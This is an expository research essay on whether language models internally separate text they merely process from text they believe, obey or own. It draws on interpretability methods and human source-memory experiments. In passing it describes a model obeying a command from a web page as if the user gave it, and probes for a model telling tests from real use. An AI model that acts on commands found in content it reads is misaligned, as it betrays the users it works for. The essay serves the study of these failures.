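# Do language models represent the difference between processing and endorsing content?

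## What processing and endorsing mean, and how an internal difference would show

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its input usually combines the developer's instructions, the user's messages, documents, web pages and the model's own earlier answers in a single stream. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of trained models, ask whether the model's internal states still separate content it merely processes from content it accepts, acts on or treats as its own. If a model treats a quoted rumour as fact, it misinforms its user. It may also delete files or send out private data if it treats a sentence on a web page as an order.

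The sentence "the vaccine failed" can appear in a conversation with a language model in several ways. A user may ask for a summary of a news article that contains it, or for a French translation of a text that includes it. The user may state it as her own opinion while asking about something else. The model may have written it two answers earlier. Or a novelist may ask for a line of dialogue for a character who distrusts doctors, and the model writes the sentence.

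The model has to process the sentence in all five settings. Processing means reading, understanding or transforming a text without committing to it. Endorsing means taking on a commitment, and the word covers three different things.

Believing content means treating it as true. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that people judge beliefs by whether they are true. A false belief is therefore defective. Translations aren't judged by whether their content is true, so a French translation of a false sentence can be perfect.

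Compliance is acting on the content as an instruction. "The vaccine failed" contains no instruction, but the article might also include one, such as "tell everyone that the vaccine failed". *Speech Acts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes one account of commands in which a listener who accepts a command adds it to a "to do list". A model that summarises the article correctly reports the instruction without adding it to its own list.

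Ownership means treating the content as one's own. A person who makes a claim is accountable for it until she withdraws it. A model would show ownership by recognising an earlier statement as its own, keeping later answers consistent with it, or withdrawing it.

| Setting of "the vaccine failed" | Belief | Compliance | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article to summarise | Depends on the evidence | With the user's request, not with the article | None |
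| Text to translate | Not needed | With the user's request | Of the French wording, not of the claim |
| User's opinion | Depends on the evidence | Nothing to comply with | None: the claim is the user's |
| Model's earlier statement | Expected, until new evidence arrives | Nothing to comply with | Yes |
| Line for a character | Not needed | With the novelist's request | Of the line as fiction, not of the claim |

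The table shows the pattern for a model that works correctly. A model may also believe an article and ignore the commands in it, or recognise an earlier answer as its own and call it a mistake. An experiment on one of the three senses therefore does not establish anything about the other two.

### Using words, mentioning them and asserting them

Philosophers' older distinction between using and mentioning a word captures part of this difference. A speaker uses the word "Jim" to talk about a man in "Jim went to Paris", but mentions it to talk about the word itself in "'Jim' has three letters". Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), which adds that philosophers disagree on exactly how to draw the distinction. Quotation marks are a poor guide, because speech has no obvious equivalent and writers often use italics or nothing at all. Some sentences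 also use and mention the same words, as when a reporter writes that a regulator said a vaccine "failed to protect", which conveys both the regulator's claim and its wording.

Language models have had trouble telling mention from use. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, collected hateful or false statements together with replies that repeat the offending words to rebut them, such as a reply explaining that a vaccine is not "an experimental gene therapy". GPT-4, a model now several generations old, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It wrongly flagged as harmful about 16% of the rebuttals where it had made this mistake, and under 5% of the others.

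Mentioning words is only one way to produce them without endorsing them. Someone who says "if the vaccine failed, the company will lose its licence" uses every word in the ordinary way but leaves open whether the vaccine failed. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished between entertaining a thought, judging it to be true, and asserting it, which is the outward sign of that judgement (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Assertion*). Philosophers call what a speaker does with a content (assert it, ask about it, command it) its force. The words alone do not determine the force, so a technician who tests a microphone in a windowless room by saying "It's raining" has not asserted anything, even if it is raining.

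Speakers who assert a sentence present themselves as believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. By asserting the first half, the speaker claims to believe that it is raining, and then denies believing it in the second half. The clash disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud from a sheet of paper.

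In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this to test twelve models. In one version, a woman called Robin sincerely makes such a statement. In the other, a teacher has asked her to read out the sentence on her worksheet and add a comment. The models judged whether what Robin says makes sense. Reading aloud raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they did not. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the share changed by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without, so most of the models were responding to whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it aloud, as well as to the words.

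It is less clear how the models did this. Zheng and colleagues also asked them what they would say in Robin's position and, separately, what they would infer about a speaker who had said it. The two sets of answers were inconsistent, which suggests that the models were not reasoning about speakers. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, which suggests that they recalled a rule about a famous puzzle. It is hard to tell from the answers alone whether a model is recalling a rule or distinguishing between saying and asserting, which is a reason to look at internal states.

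### What happens to text inside a model

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe two operations in each layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both operations add their results to the token's existing vector. This vector, which every layer updates, is called the residual stream. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

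The model receives its own words as input in the same form as anyone else's. Because information flows only forwards, the vector at "failed" in the vaccine sentence can reflect only the text up to that point. If the claim is revealed as a hoax later in an article, the correction can show only in the vectors of later tokens, so a researcher looking for a mark of disbelief at "failed" would miss it.

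Chat models can also use the chat template, a fixed format in which software writes out a conversation before the model processes it. Special tokens called role tags open each message and label its source as system (the developer's instructions), user, assistant (the model), reasoning or tool. The tags are in the same token stream as the rest of the text, and nothing in the architecture makes the model treat messages according to their tags. Any effect they have comes from training.

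Researchers commonly look for a property in the residual stream as a direction. Suppose that they record the vector *h* at the word "failed" in many passages whose writer asserts the sentence, and in many whose writer only quotes it. They average each group and subtract:

*d* = mean(*h*, asserted) − mean(*h*, quoted)

The vector *d* points from the quoted cases towards the asserted ones, and the dot product *h* · *d* measures how far along that direction a new case lies. A probe is a simple classifier that learns such a direction from labelled examples. The usual kind computes σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*, and σ converts the result to a probability.

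Steering reverses the procedure. The researcher replaces *h* with *h* + α*d* while the model is running, where α sets the strength, and observes how the output changes. The researcher can also delete the part of *h* that lies along *d*.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, combined reading and controlling representations in one method and distinguished concepts from functions. To find the concept of honesty, they would show the model various texts and ask how much honesty each contains. To find the function, they would compare runs in which the model has to be honest with runs in which it does not have to be. The two procedures may find different directions, and only the second concerns something the model does.

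Probes find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … , with almost every *f* equal to zero

Each dictionary entry is a feature, and *f* measures how active the feature is. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. If a feature were named "vaccine failure" for this reason, a reader could not tell from the name whether the model is reading about a failed vaccine, is about to write about one, or accepts the failure as fact.

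### Three tests for a claimed representation

Anyone who claims to have found the internal difference between asserted and quoted text must first show that a probe can recover it from internal states, in passages outside the probe's training data. This readout test is easy to pass. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether test questions leaked into a model's training data, summarises the consensus that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a stated control, such as a second probe with randomised labels. A failed probe is weak evidence against the claim, since it shows only that the difference is not linearly readable at that point in the model.

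A probe can succeed even more easily in the vaccine example, because attention has already carried information from the surrounding words to the token "failed". The probe can pick up traces of "translate" or "summarise" and sort the settings correctly without detecting anything like endorsement.

The confound test requires that the internal difference not be a by-product of wording, format or position. Position is a particular problem in research on roles, because the system message normally comes first in a conversation and an answer follows its question. A probe trained to detect who is speaking can instead detect how far into the conversation the text appears. Researchers can avoid these confounds by keeping the sentence and its position fixed and changing only the property of interest.

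Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, can pass the readout test and fail this one. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The test prompts came from standard benchmarks, and the real-use prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats, with lengths matched. A typical probe labelled 98.8% of the benchmark prompts as tests and none of the chat messages. But the probe had learned to detect the format of exam questions. When Devbunova had another model rewrite chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. When the rewriting changed only the tone, from casual to academic, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests.

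Devbunova also trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, so that format no longer predicted the answer. Its error on the rewritten chat messages fell sharply, to 7.2%. But every real-use prompt in the experiment came from ShareGPT, so the new probe may have learned something about that collection.

A probe direction also depends on the prompts contrasted to build it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built difference-of-means directions for evaluation awareness in ten models, using identical task text and 36 combinations of framing, and compared them by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two directions from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different framings, meant to capture the same concept, had a cosine of only 0.37. This does not show that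 models lack the concept. But researchers build directions for truthfulness and refusal in the same way, so a direction from a single pair of prompts deserves little trust in those cases either.

Under the intervention test, changing the state must change behaviour in the way the claim predicts. A probe alone cannot show this, because the model may not use the information that the probe extracts. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) had GPT-J, a model from 2021, judge a set of true and false statements. Its direct answers were right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing, while a probe on its internal states reached 71.0%. Part of the gap may be because the probe, unlike the model, was trained on labelled answers.

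Herrmann and Levinstein give a hypothetical example of how to test whether an internal state functions as a belief. A researcher asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain, and pushes its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the state was functioning as a belief, because changing it changed a decision that depends on it. For the other senses, changing a state that represents compliance should determine whether the model acts on a command buried in an article, and changing one that represents ownership should determine whether the model acknowledges a statement as its own. A random push of the same size should have none of these specific effects. This comparison is needed because a strong enough push in any direction damages the output.

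A representation must also be able to be wrong, a condition that Herrmann and Levinstein discuss and attribute to the philosopher Harding. A state that marks text as the model's own should sometimes mark words that somebody else wrote, much as people sometimes misremember where they heard something. These errors help researchers learn what the state responds to.

### The objection that there is nothing to endorse

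Some philosophers reject the question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a definite meaning on a given occasion only because a speaker intends one. "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or sports equipment, depending on which one the speaker means. They argue that language models cannot have such intentions, given how the models are trained and how they process information. If so, a model's output "the vaccine failed" has no meaning, and the model has no content to endorse.

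Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues differently for the narrower conclusion that current models cannot assert. On this account, human assertion passes on knowledge through cooperation, which involves respect for the listener's aims. If models showed such respect, people would owe them respect in return, but Almotahari holds that people owe them no such respect. Defenders of machine assertion point out that passengers learn as much from a computer's airport announcement as from an employee's, and they are content to call the computer's announcement "quasi-assertion". On Almotahari's argument, quasi-assertion passes on information in a different way from human assertion.

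In its simpler and most common form, the objection is that a language model believes nothing because it only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this mistakenly infers how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in many matters because doing so helped them reproduce. Training a model to predict text may likewise reward it for tracking what is true and who claimed it. For example, the next line of a courtroom transcript depends on whether the witness or the lawyer has just spoken.

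The arguments about meaning and assertion need a different, functional answer. The question is whether some internal state differs between the translated sentence and the believed one, and whether that difference changes what the model does next. The answer can be yes even if the model experiences nothing and its words, strictly speaking, mean nothing. Whether such a state counts as a belief depends on one's theory of belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that language agents, which are systems built around a language model, would have beliefs under a wide range of theories, though it allows that they might not under a theory tied closely to human psychology. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses behavioural evidence and finds it useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, in the sense that an inferred belief helps to predict their outputs.

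Still, a model that predicts dialogue well must keep track of every speaker's commitments, and the assistant may be just one more speaker. An internal state that marks the assistant's claims would then resemble a novelist's notes on a character. This changes little for belief and compliance, because users deal with the assistant and its commitments determine what they get. It makes the claim about ownership more modest, because "the model's own words" would mean the words of the assistant role. An experiment could show that the model distinguishes those words from others without showing that there is any self behind them.

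## What research on human memory says about tracking sources

People also have to separate what they said or thought from what they read or heard, often long after the event. Psychologists call judging where remembered information came from "source monitoring", and they call the part that separates what people produced themselves from what came from outside "reality monitoring". This research bears mainly on ownership, because it explains how people mistake somebody else's idea for their own. A second group of experiments bears on belief, because they test whether people can understand a claim without accepting it. Neither deals with compliance directly, but a mistake about the source can lead to it, as when an employee carries out an order that she wrongly remembers as her manager's.

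### How people infer where a memory came from

The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the idea of reality monitoring in 1981 to explain how people tell memories of thoughts from memories of real events, and why they sometimes confuse the two. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out a wider framework that covers all kinds of sources, including cases where people mix up two speakers or confuse fiction with fact.

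According to the framework, a memory typically has no label that states its source. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, explain that people infer the source from the features they recall. Memories of real events usually contain more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of mental effort, such as forming an image. Somebody who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio.

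*Monitoring what is real*, a paper on reality monitoring in healthy people, describes two ways to reach such a judgement. People may match the memory against earlier memories of a similar kind, or they may weigh its features together. A simple formula illustrates the weighing:

score = *w*₁ × sensory detail + *w*₂ × detail of time and place − *w*₃ × traces of mental effort

A high score suggests a real event and a low score suggests a thought. Like a linear probe, the formula is a weighted sum of evidence. In both cases the evidence can mislead because the features of different sources overlap. For example, some dreams are more vivid than some waking events.

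People usually make these judgements quickly and without deliberation. They can also check more slowly, by retrieving other memories and reasoning about them. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, and then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. People check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. The framework explains correct and incorrect judgements by the same processes.

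Beliefs seem to work similarly. According to *The effect of disagreement on children’s source memory performance*, people store most of their beliefs without recording the source and work it out later, partly from assumptions about which sources suit which beliefs. They may still have considered the source when they formed the belief.

### Experiments on mistaken and forgotten sources

Psychologists study reality monitoring by having people produce some words and receive others. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, had pairs of students take turns producing words while others listened, and later asked who had said each word. The speakers were better at this than the listeners, who had to tell two outside voices apart. The framework predicts this result if producing a word leaves traces that hearing it does not.

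In *Reality monitoring and psychotic hallucinations*, Bentall, Baker and Havers (1991) had patients and healthy volunteers answer clues and listen to pairs of associated words. Some clues were easy and others difficult, to vary the mental effort behind an answer. A week later, participants had to sort a mixed list by source. In *Monitoring what is real*, healthy participants either spoke or only thought during the task. They were less accurate about the source when they had only thought, and when they had heard the words rather than seen them. In every condition, they mistook items they had produced themselves for items from an outside source more often than the reverse.

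Misleading cues cause predictable errors. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people were more likely to claim they had seen an object they had only imagined if it resembled something they had seen. The errors increased with the number of similar objects. Expectations mislead people too. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of readers who attribute a statement to a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. This guess is often right, but it fails whenever a source publishes something atypical.

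The best-known mistake about who came up with an idea is cryptomnesia, or unintentional plagiarism. In 1989 the psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had groups of people take turns naming members of a category. They then asked the participants to recall their own answers and to think of new ones. Participants claimed other people's answers as their own in 3 to 9 percent of cases, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018).

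*Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) reports substantially more plagiarism in a word-search puzzle in which each participant took turns with a "computer partner". The length of the delay and how thoroughly people had processed the words both affected the rate. In *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, similarity between sources, distraction and the setting in which people recalled the answers also affected plagiarism. A review, *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), concludes that source monitoring is the most plausible explanation. People also make the opposite mistake of including their own ideas when they try to recall a partner's. In some experiments, they do this more often than they plagiarise.

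Memory for a source is more fragile than memory for content. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes that poor attention during learning harms memory for the source more than recognition of the item. Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1994) suggest that ageing may have a similar effect. When people have to answer very quickly, they can tell whether an item is familiar before they can tell whether they saw or imagined it.

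In the sleeper effect, people at first discount a message from a source they distrust, but the message may influence their beliefs more some weeks later. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students the same articles under the names of trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trusted sources changed more opinions at first, but this advantage had disappeared four weeks later. Herbert Kelman and Hovland then found that reminding people of the source restored the difference. The participants apparently still remembered the source but had stopped connecting it with the message. Later attempts to reproduce the sleeper effect had mixed results. It appears most reliably when people learn that the source is untrustworthy only after reading the message.

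### Whether understanding a claim means accepting it

In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested two views of how understanding a statement relates to believing it. Descartes thought people first understand a statement and then accept or reject it. Spinoza thought people accept a statement as part of understanding it and can reject it only afterwards.

Gilbert and colleagues compared the mind to a library. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction, which saves work if most books are non-fiction. Both give the same answers once they have read every book. But if someone asks about a new novel before the librarian has read it, the Cartesian librarian answers that it has no tag yet, while the Spinozan librarian takes it for non-fiction. The experiments therefore interrupted people before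 they had finished processing a statement.

In one experiment, 35 students read invented definitions such as "A twyrin is a doctor", most of which were followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, the students had to press a button when a tone sounded just afterwards. In another experiment, students saw smiling men and learned whether each was really happy. Students later had to remember which definitions were true in the first experiment and which smiles were sincere in the second.

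| Correct answers in Gilbert and colleagues' experiments | Without interruption | With interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True definitions | 55% | 58% |
| False definitions | 55% | 35% |
| Sincere smiles | 60% | 65% |
| Insincere smiles | 65% | 35% |

Interruption harmed memory only for what was false, as Spinoza's view predicts. It made no difference whether the students learned that a smile was insincere before or after they saw it, so warning them first did not seem to help. But each student saw only two interrupted false definitions and two interrupted insincere smiles, one with the warning before it and one with the warning after, so a real benefit of early warnings could easily have gone unnoticed.

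In a third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and then judged statements about it. They had speed-read some of these statements about ten seconds earlier without judging them. Speed-reading lowered their accuracy on false statements from 83.1% to 75.5% and raised it on true ones from 91.6% to 95.9%. Familiarity alone does not explain this, because students who had judged a false statement the first time did better on it the second time.

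In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone moved from memory to decisions. Participants read crime reports in which the colour of the text showed which statements were false, and then recommended a prison term of up to 20 years. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other less serious. To distract some participants, the experiment also had them watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. According to Read the Sequences' *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, distracted participants recommended an average of 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 5.83 years when they made it look less serious, compared with 7.03 and 6.03 years for participants who were not distracted.

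Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, argued that these results depend on the kind of statement. Somebody who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor still has no idea what a twyrin is, so they can only remember the original statement marked as false. But somebody who learns that a man does not own a television can imagine him as unusual, perhaps bookish. Hasson and colleagues showed 20 students faces with statements of both kinds, sometimes interrupting with a tone. Interruption made students remember false statements as true only when they could learn nothing useful from the statement being false.

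Their second experiment tested for acceptance more directly. Sixteen students read a statement such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", then decided as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was a word. They recognised "optimist" in 626 milliseconds when they knew that the statement was true, 698 when they did not know whether it was true, and 721 when they knew that it was false. If people automatically accepted whatever they understood, the first two times should have been about the same. The students had no reason to reject the undecided statements, so rejection does not explain the slow responses that followed them. A defender of Gilbert could use it to explain only the slow responses after false statements, which stayed on the screen for four seconds and so gave the students time to reject them.

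Prior knowledge also affects whether people accept false statements. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out that most of the evidence for Gilbert's account comes from invented facts, which people can't have prior knowledge of. In four experiments, they found that people with relevant knowledge can reject false statements quickly and with little effort. Marsh and Yang (2017) likewise report that people tolerate errors less the more blatant they are. Ruth Mayo's review, *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way in the Battle*, describes further evidence that people reject false information spontaneously.

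Other results suggest that Gilbert underestimated the problem. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, adapted the crime reports as recordings. One speaker read the true statements and another the false ones, and the listeners knew which was which. Half of the 74 listeners were also distracted by having to count forms of a French verb. The false statements swayed judgements by about half a standard deviation in both groups. In further experiments, the bias was weaker when the statements were separate items in a list, as in many laboratory studies, than when they formed a story.

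The evidence supports the claim that people can know a statement is false and still let it influence what they remember and decide. This is most likely when they know little about the subject, when knowing the statement is false gives them no other information, or when the statement is part of a coherent story. The evidence does not support the broader claim that people believe everything they understand.

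### Four predictions for language models

If language models also infer sources from cues, misleading cues should cause errors. A model might treat a message tagged as the user's as the developer's instructions because it is written in the developer's style. This complicates the confound test for internal representations. A researcher would normally reject a role probe that tracked writing style, but if the model itself infers roles from style, the probe may accurately reflect how the model assigns them. The researcher can check by putting text in one role's style under another role's tag and seeing whether the model's behaviour follows the style or the tag.

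Another prediction is that a model's accuracy about the source of a passage falls sooner than its accuracy about the content. In a long conversation, a model might still repeat a figure correctly after it has stopped attributing the figure to the company that supplied it. Testing this requires asking about both the content and the source of the same passage at increasing distances from it.

Self-produced material should be distinguishable from material that came from elsewhere. In people, the distinguishing feature is probably traces of mental effort. In a model, it would be a difference between its internal states for its own messages and for the same text in another role. Researchers have already adapted reality-monitoring tests for language models. The human results give little reason to expect this feature to be perfectly reliable, since even the people who produced the words made mistakes.

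If models resemble people, rejecting a claim should be an extra step that can fail. A model that has just read "the following report is false" might still use the report in a later answer. Such failures should be more common when the claim is about an unfamiliar subject than when it contradicts what the model learned in training. They should also be more common when the warning offers no alternative, as in "the meeting is not on Tuesday" rather than "the meeting is on Thursday, not Tuesday". Researchers can look for the report's influence before it appears in an answer by comparing the model's internal states with and without the report.

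The human errors have counterparts in models:

| Error | In people | In a language model | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking another's text for one's own | Unintentional plagiarism | The model defends a claim that someone else wrote into its turn (a prefill) | Ownership |
| Taking one's own text for another's | Crediting a partner with one's own answer | The model attributes its own earlier estimate to the user | Ownership |
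| Keeping the content but losing its source | The sleeper effect | The model presents a rumour from an article as fact, or obeys a command from a web page as if the user had given it | Belief or compliance |

These errors can occur together. A model that attributes its own guess to the user may then rely on that guess more, because the user seems to have confirmed it.

### Where the analogy with memory breaks down

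People and language models differ mainly in what information they have when they need to identify a source. A person remembers only some features of a conversation, while a language model still has the whole conversation in its context, including the role tags, and attention can draw on those tags at any later point. If the model attributes a statement to the wrong speaker, it has misread information that is still in its context.

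This makes errors easier to diagnose in models than in people. A researcher can rerun the same conversation up to the mistake and ask who made the claim. If the model names the right speaker but still treats the rumour as fact in its other answers, it can recover the source but isn't using it. Kelman and Hovland's participants were in a similar position before the reminder.

Language models sometimes have no record of where content came from. A model learns facts in training but usually not the source of each one, much as people keep beliefs after forgetting their sources. Software may also shorten a long conversation to a summary and drop the attributions. A role tag covers a whole message, so if a user pastes in an email from a colleague, the email appears under the user's tag. Even a model that reads every tag correctly then has to use cues such as wording to infer where the colleague's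 text begins and ends.

Traces of mental effort do not carry over either. Given the same preceding text, the same words produce the same internal states in a model, whoever wrote them. If a prefill contains exactly what the model would have written, there is no internal difference to find. Any mark of ownership has to come from the role tag, or from how well the words match the model's own predictions. A standard measure of this match is surprisal:

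surprisal = −log *p*(next token | preceding text)

A model's own text will usually have low surprisal, because the software picked its tokens from the model's predictions. But a cliché in somebody else's message will also have low surprisal. A model that relied on surprisal alone would misclassify the cliché as its own text, and might misclassify its own more unusual sentences as somebody else's.

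Gilbert's interruptions have no exact counterpart in a model, because every token passes through all the layers. The closest equivalent is to make the model answer without reasoning first. The order of claim and warning also matters for a model, though it may not matter in the same way for people. A warning that follows the claim can affect only the states of tokens after the claim, so the architecture makes rejection an extra step. If the warning comes first, the model could represent the claim as false from the start, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

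## Concepts a model has read and concepts it is about to use

A model that translates "the vaccine failed" into French reads about a failure and then writes about one. If the same internal feature is active during both, its activity shows only what the text is about. If reading and writing rely on different features, researchers can tell whether the model has only read a concept or is about to use it. A model can use a concept without endorsing it, as it does in the translation. But it has to use a concept to assert it or act on it, so a state that reflects only reading can't be a sign of endorsement.

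### Features that respond to words and features that produce them

Researchers can look at the words a sparse-autoencoder feature promotes as well as the texts that activate it. The logit lens is a simple way to find those words. It multiplies a vector from inside the model by the unembedding matrix, which the model itself applies only to its final vectors, to score every token in the vocabulary.

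Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each feature promotes most, and then gave every feature two scores. The input score measures whether the feature responds to the same words that it promotes:

input score = share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on its list

For the output score, they made the feature much more active while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and measured what happened to the highest-ranked token on the list:

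output score = *P*(feature amplified) − *P*(feature unchanged), where *P* = (1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size) × probability

Among 100 random features from each layer of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, those in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both, so the features that recognise a word are mostly different from the ones that produce it.

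One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a feature for "hair" in layer 22 made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar division in 2025 using attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another while a model answers a single prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas using features for Dallas and Texas, and features the researchers labelled "say a capital" and "say Austin".

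An active output feature is still weak evidence of endorsement, because a "say failed" feature would be active whether the model was translating the vaccine sentence, quoting it or asserting it. The two scores also depend on lists of words, so a feature that represents something more abstract may score low on both, as features in the middle layers typically did. This may be because those features are involved in steps between reading the input and producing the output.

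### Unspoken words in the middle layers

The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers because it ignores everything that the later layers would still do to the vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. It works in three steps:

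1. The researchers take the residual-stream vector *h* at one token and layer, and calculate how a tiny change to it would alter the final-layer vectors at that token and all later ones. A matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, records these effects.
2. They average the matrices over many positions in 1,000 texts. The average, *J*, keeps the effect that a state generally has and removes effects specific to one context.
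3. To read a new vector, they multiply it by *J*, normalise the result and apply the unembedding matrix *W*. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*))

In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, many of the lens's highest-scoring tokens were neither in the input nor next in the output. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the answer matching the new word on 70% of 50 similar prompts, which suggests that the model used these unspoken words to reach its answers.

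A state can also hold a concept unrelated to the text the model is writing. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, and "fruit" and "thinking" in some of them. In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the next piece of the word. In general, the readings were mostly noise in the first third of the layers and became predictions of the next token near the end.

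The lens also helps distinguish two ways a model uses what it has read. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read the question about them. When they asked which language a passage was in, the model answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently still processed the passage as Spanish and used the swapped direction only to name the language or reason about it.

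In another experiment, the model had to continue a text whose lines were all about the same width. It broke its lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked how long a line was. Models can therefore use information that the lens doesn't show, so a word's absence from the lens is not evidence that the model has ignored it.

A word's presence in the lens also needs careful interpretation, because reading alone can put it there. After the model had read only "shark" in a list, the lens already showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". Mentioning a concept sometimes brought it into the lens almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. The model could readily use a word that appears in the lens, but it may never do so.

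### Telling injected concepts from text

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a method called concept injection, which adds patterns representing concepts to models' internal states, and asked the models about them. To make the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average state for other words. The pattern therefore comes from a model about to talk about bread, so it is closer to an output feature than to a record of having read the word.

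In the first experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection started just before the question and continued throughout the answer. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before it mentioned the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own writing. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. They reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

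Injections did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result. But the model's ability to notice injections depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

A model might pass this test by mistaking the injected concept for a word in its input. Lindsey therefore injected an unrelated concept over the tokens of a sentence, and asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models scored well above chance on both tasks. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but both did much worse without an instruction to answer immediately.

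This is close to a reality-monitoring test, with the injected concept in place of something a person has imagined. But the model may not need to label either item as text or thought. Lindsey suggests that the two questions may use different attention heads, some retrieving the text from early layers and others retrieving the concept from later ones. That would fit Arad and colleagues' finding that early features mostly recognise words and later ones mostly produce them. The model would then retrieve each answer from the right layers without comparing the text with the concept.

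The third experiment tested whether models could call up a concept themselves. Lindsey asked them to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". As they wrote the sentence, the models' states moved towards the pattern for the word in both cases, but more when they were told to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. In Opus 4.1, the pattern faded by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on what the model wrote.

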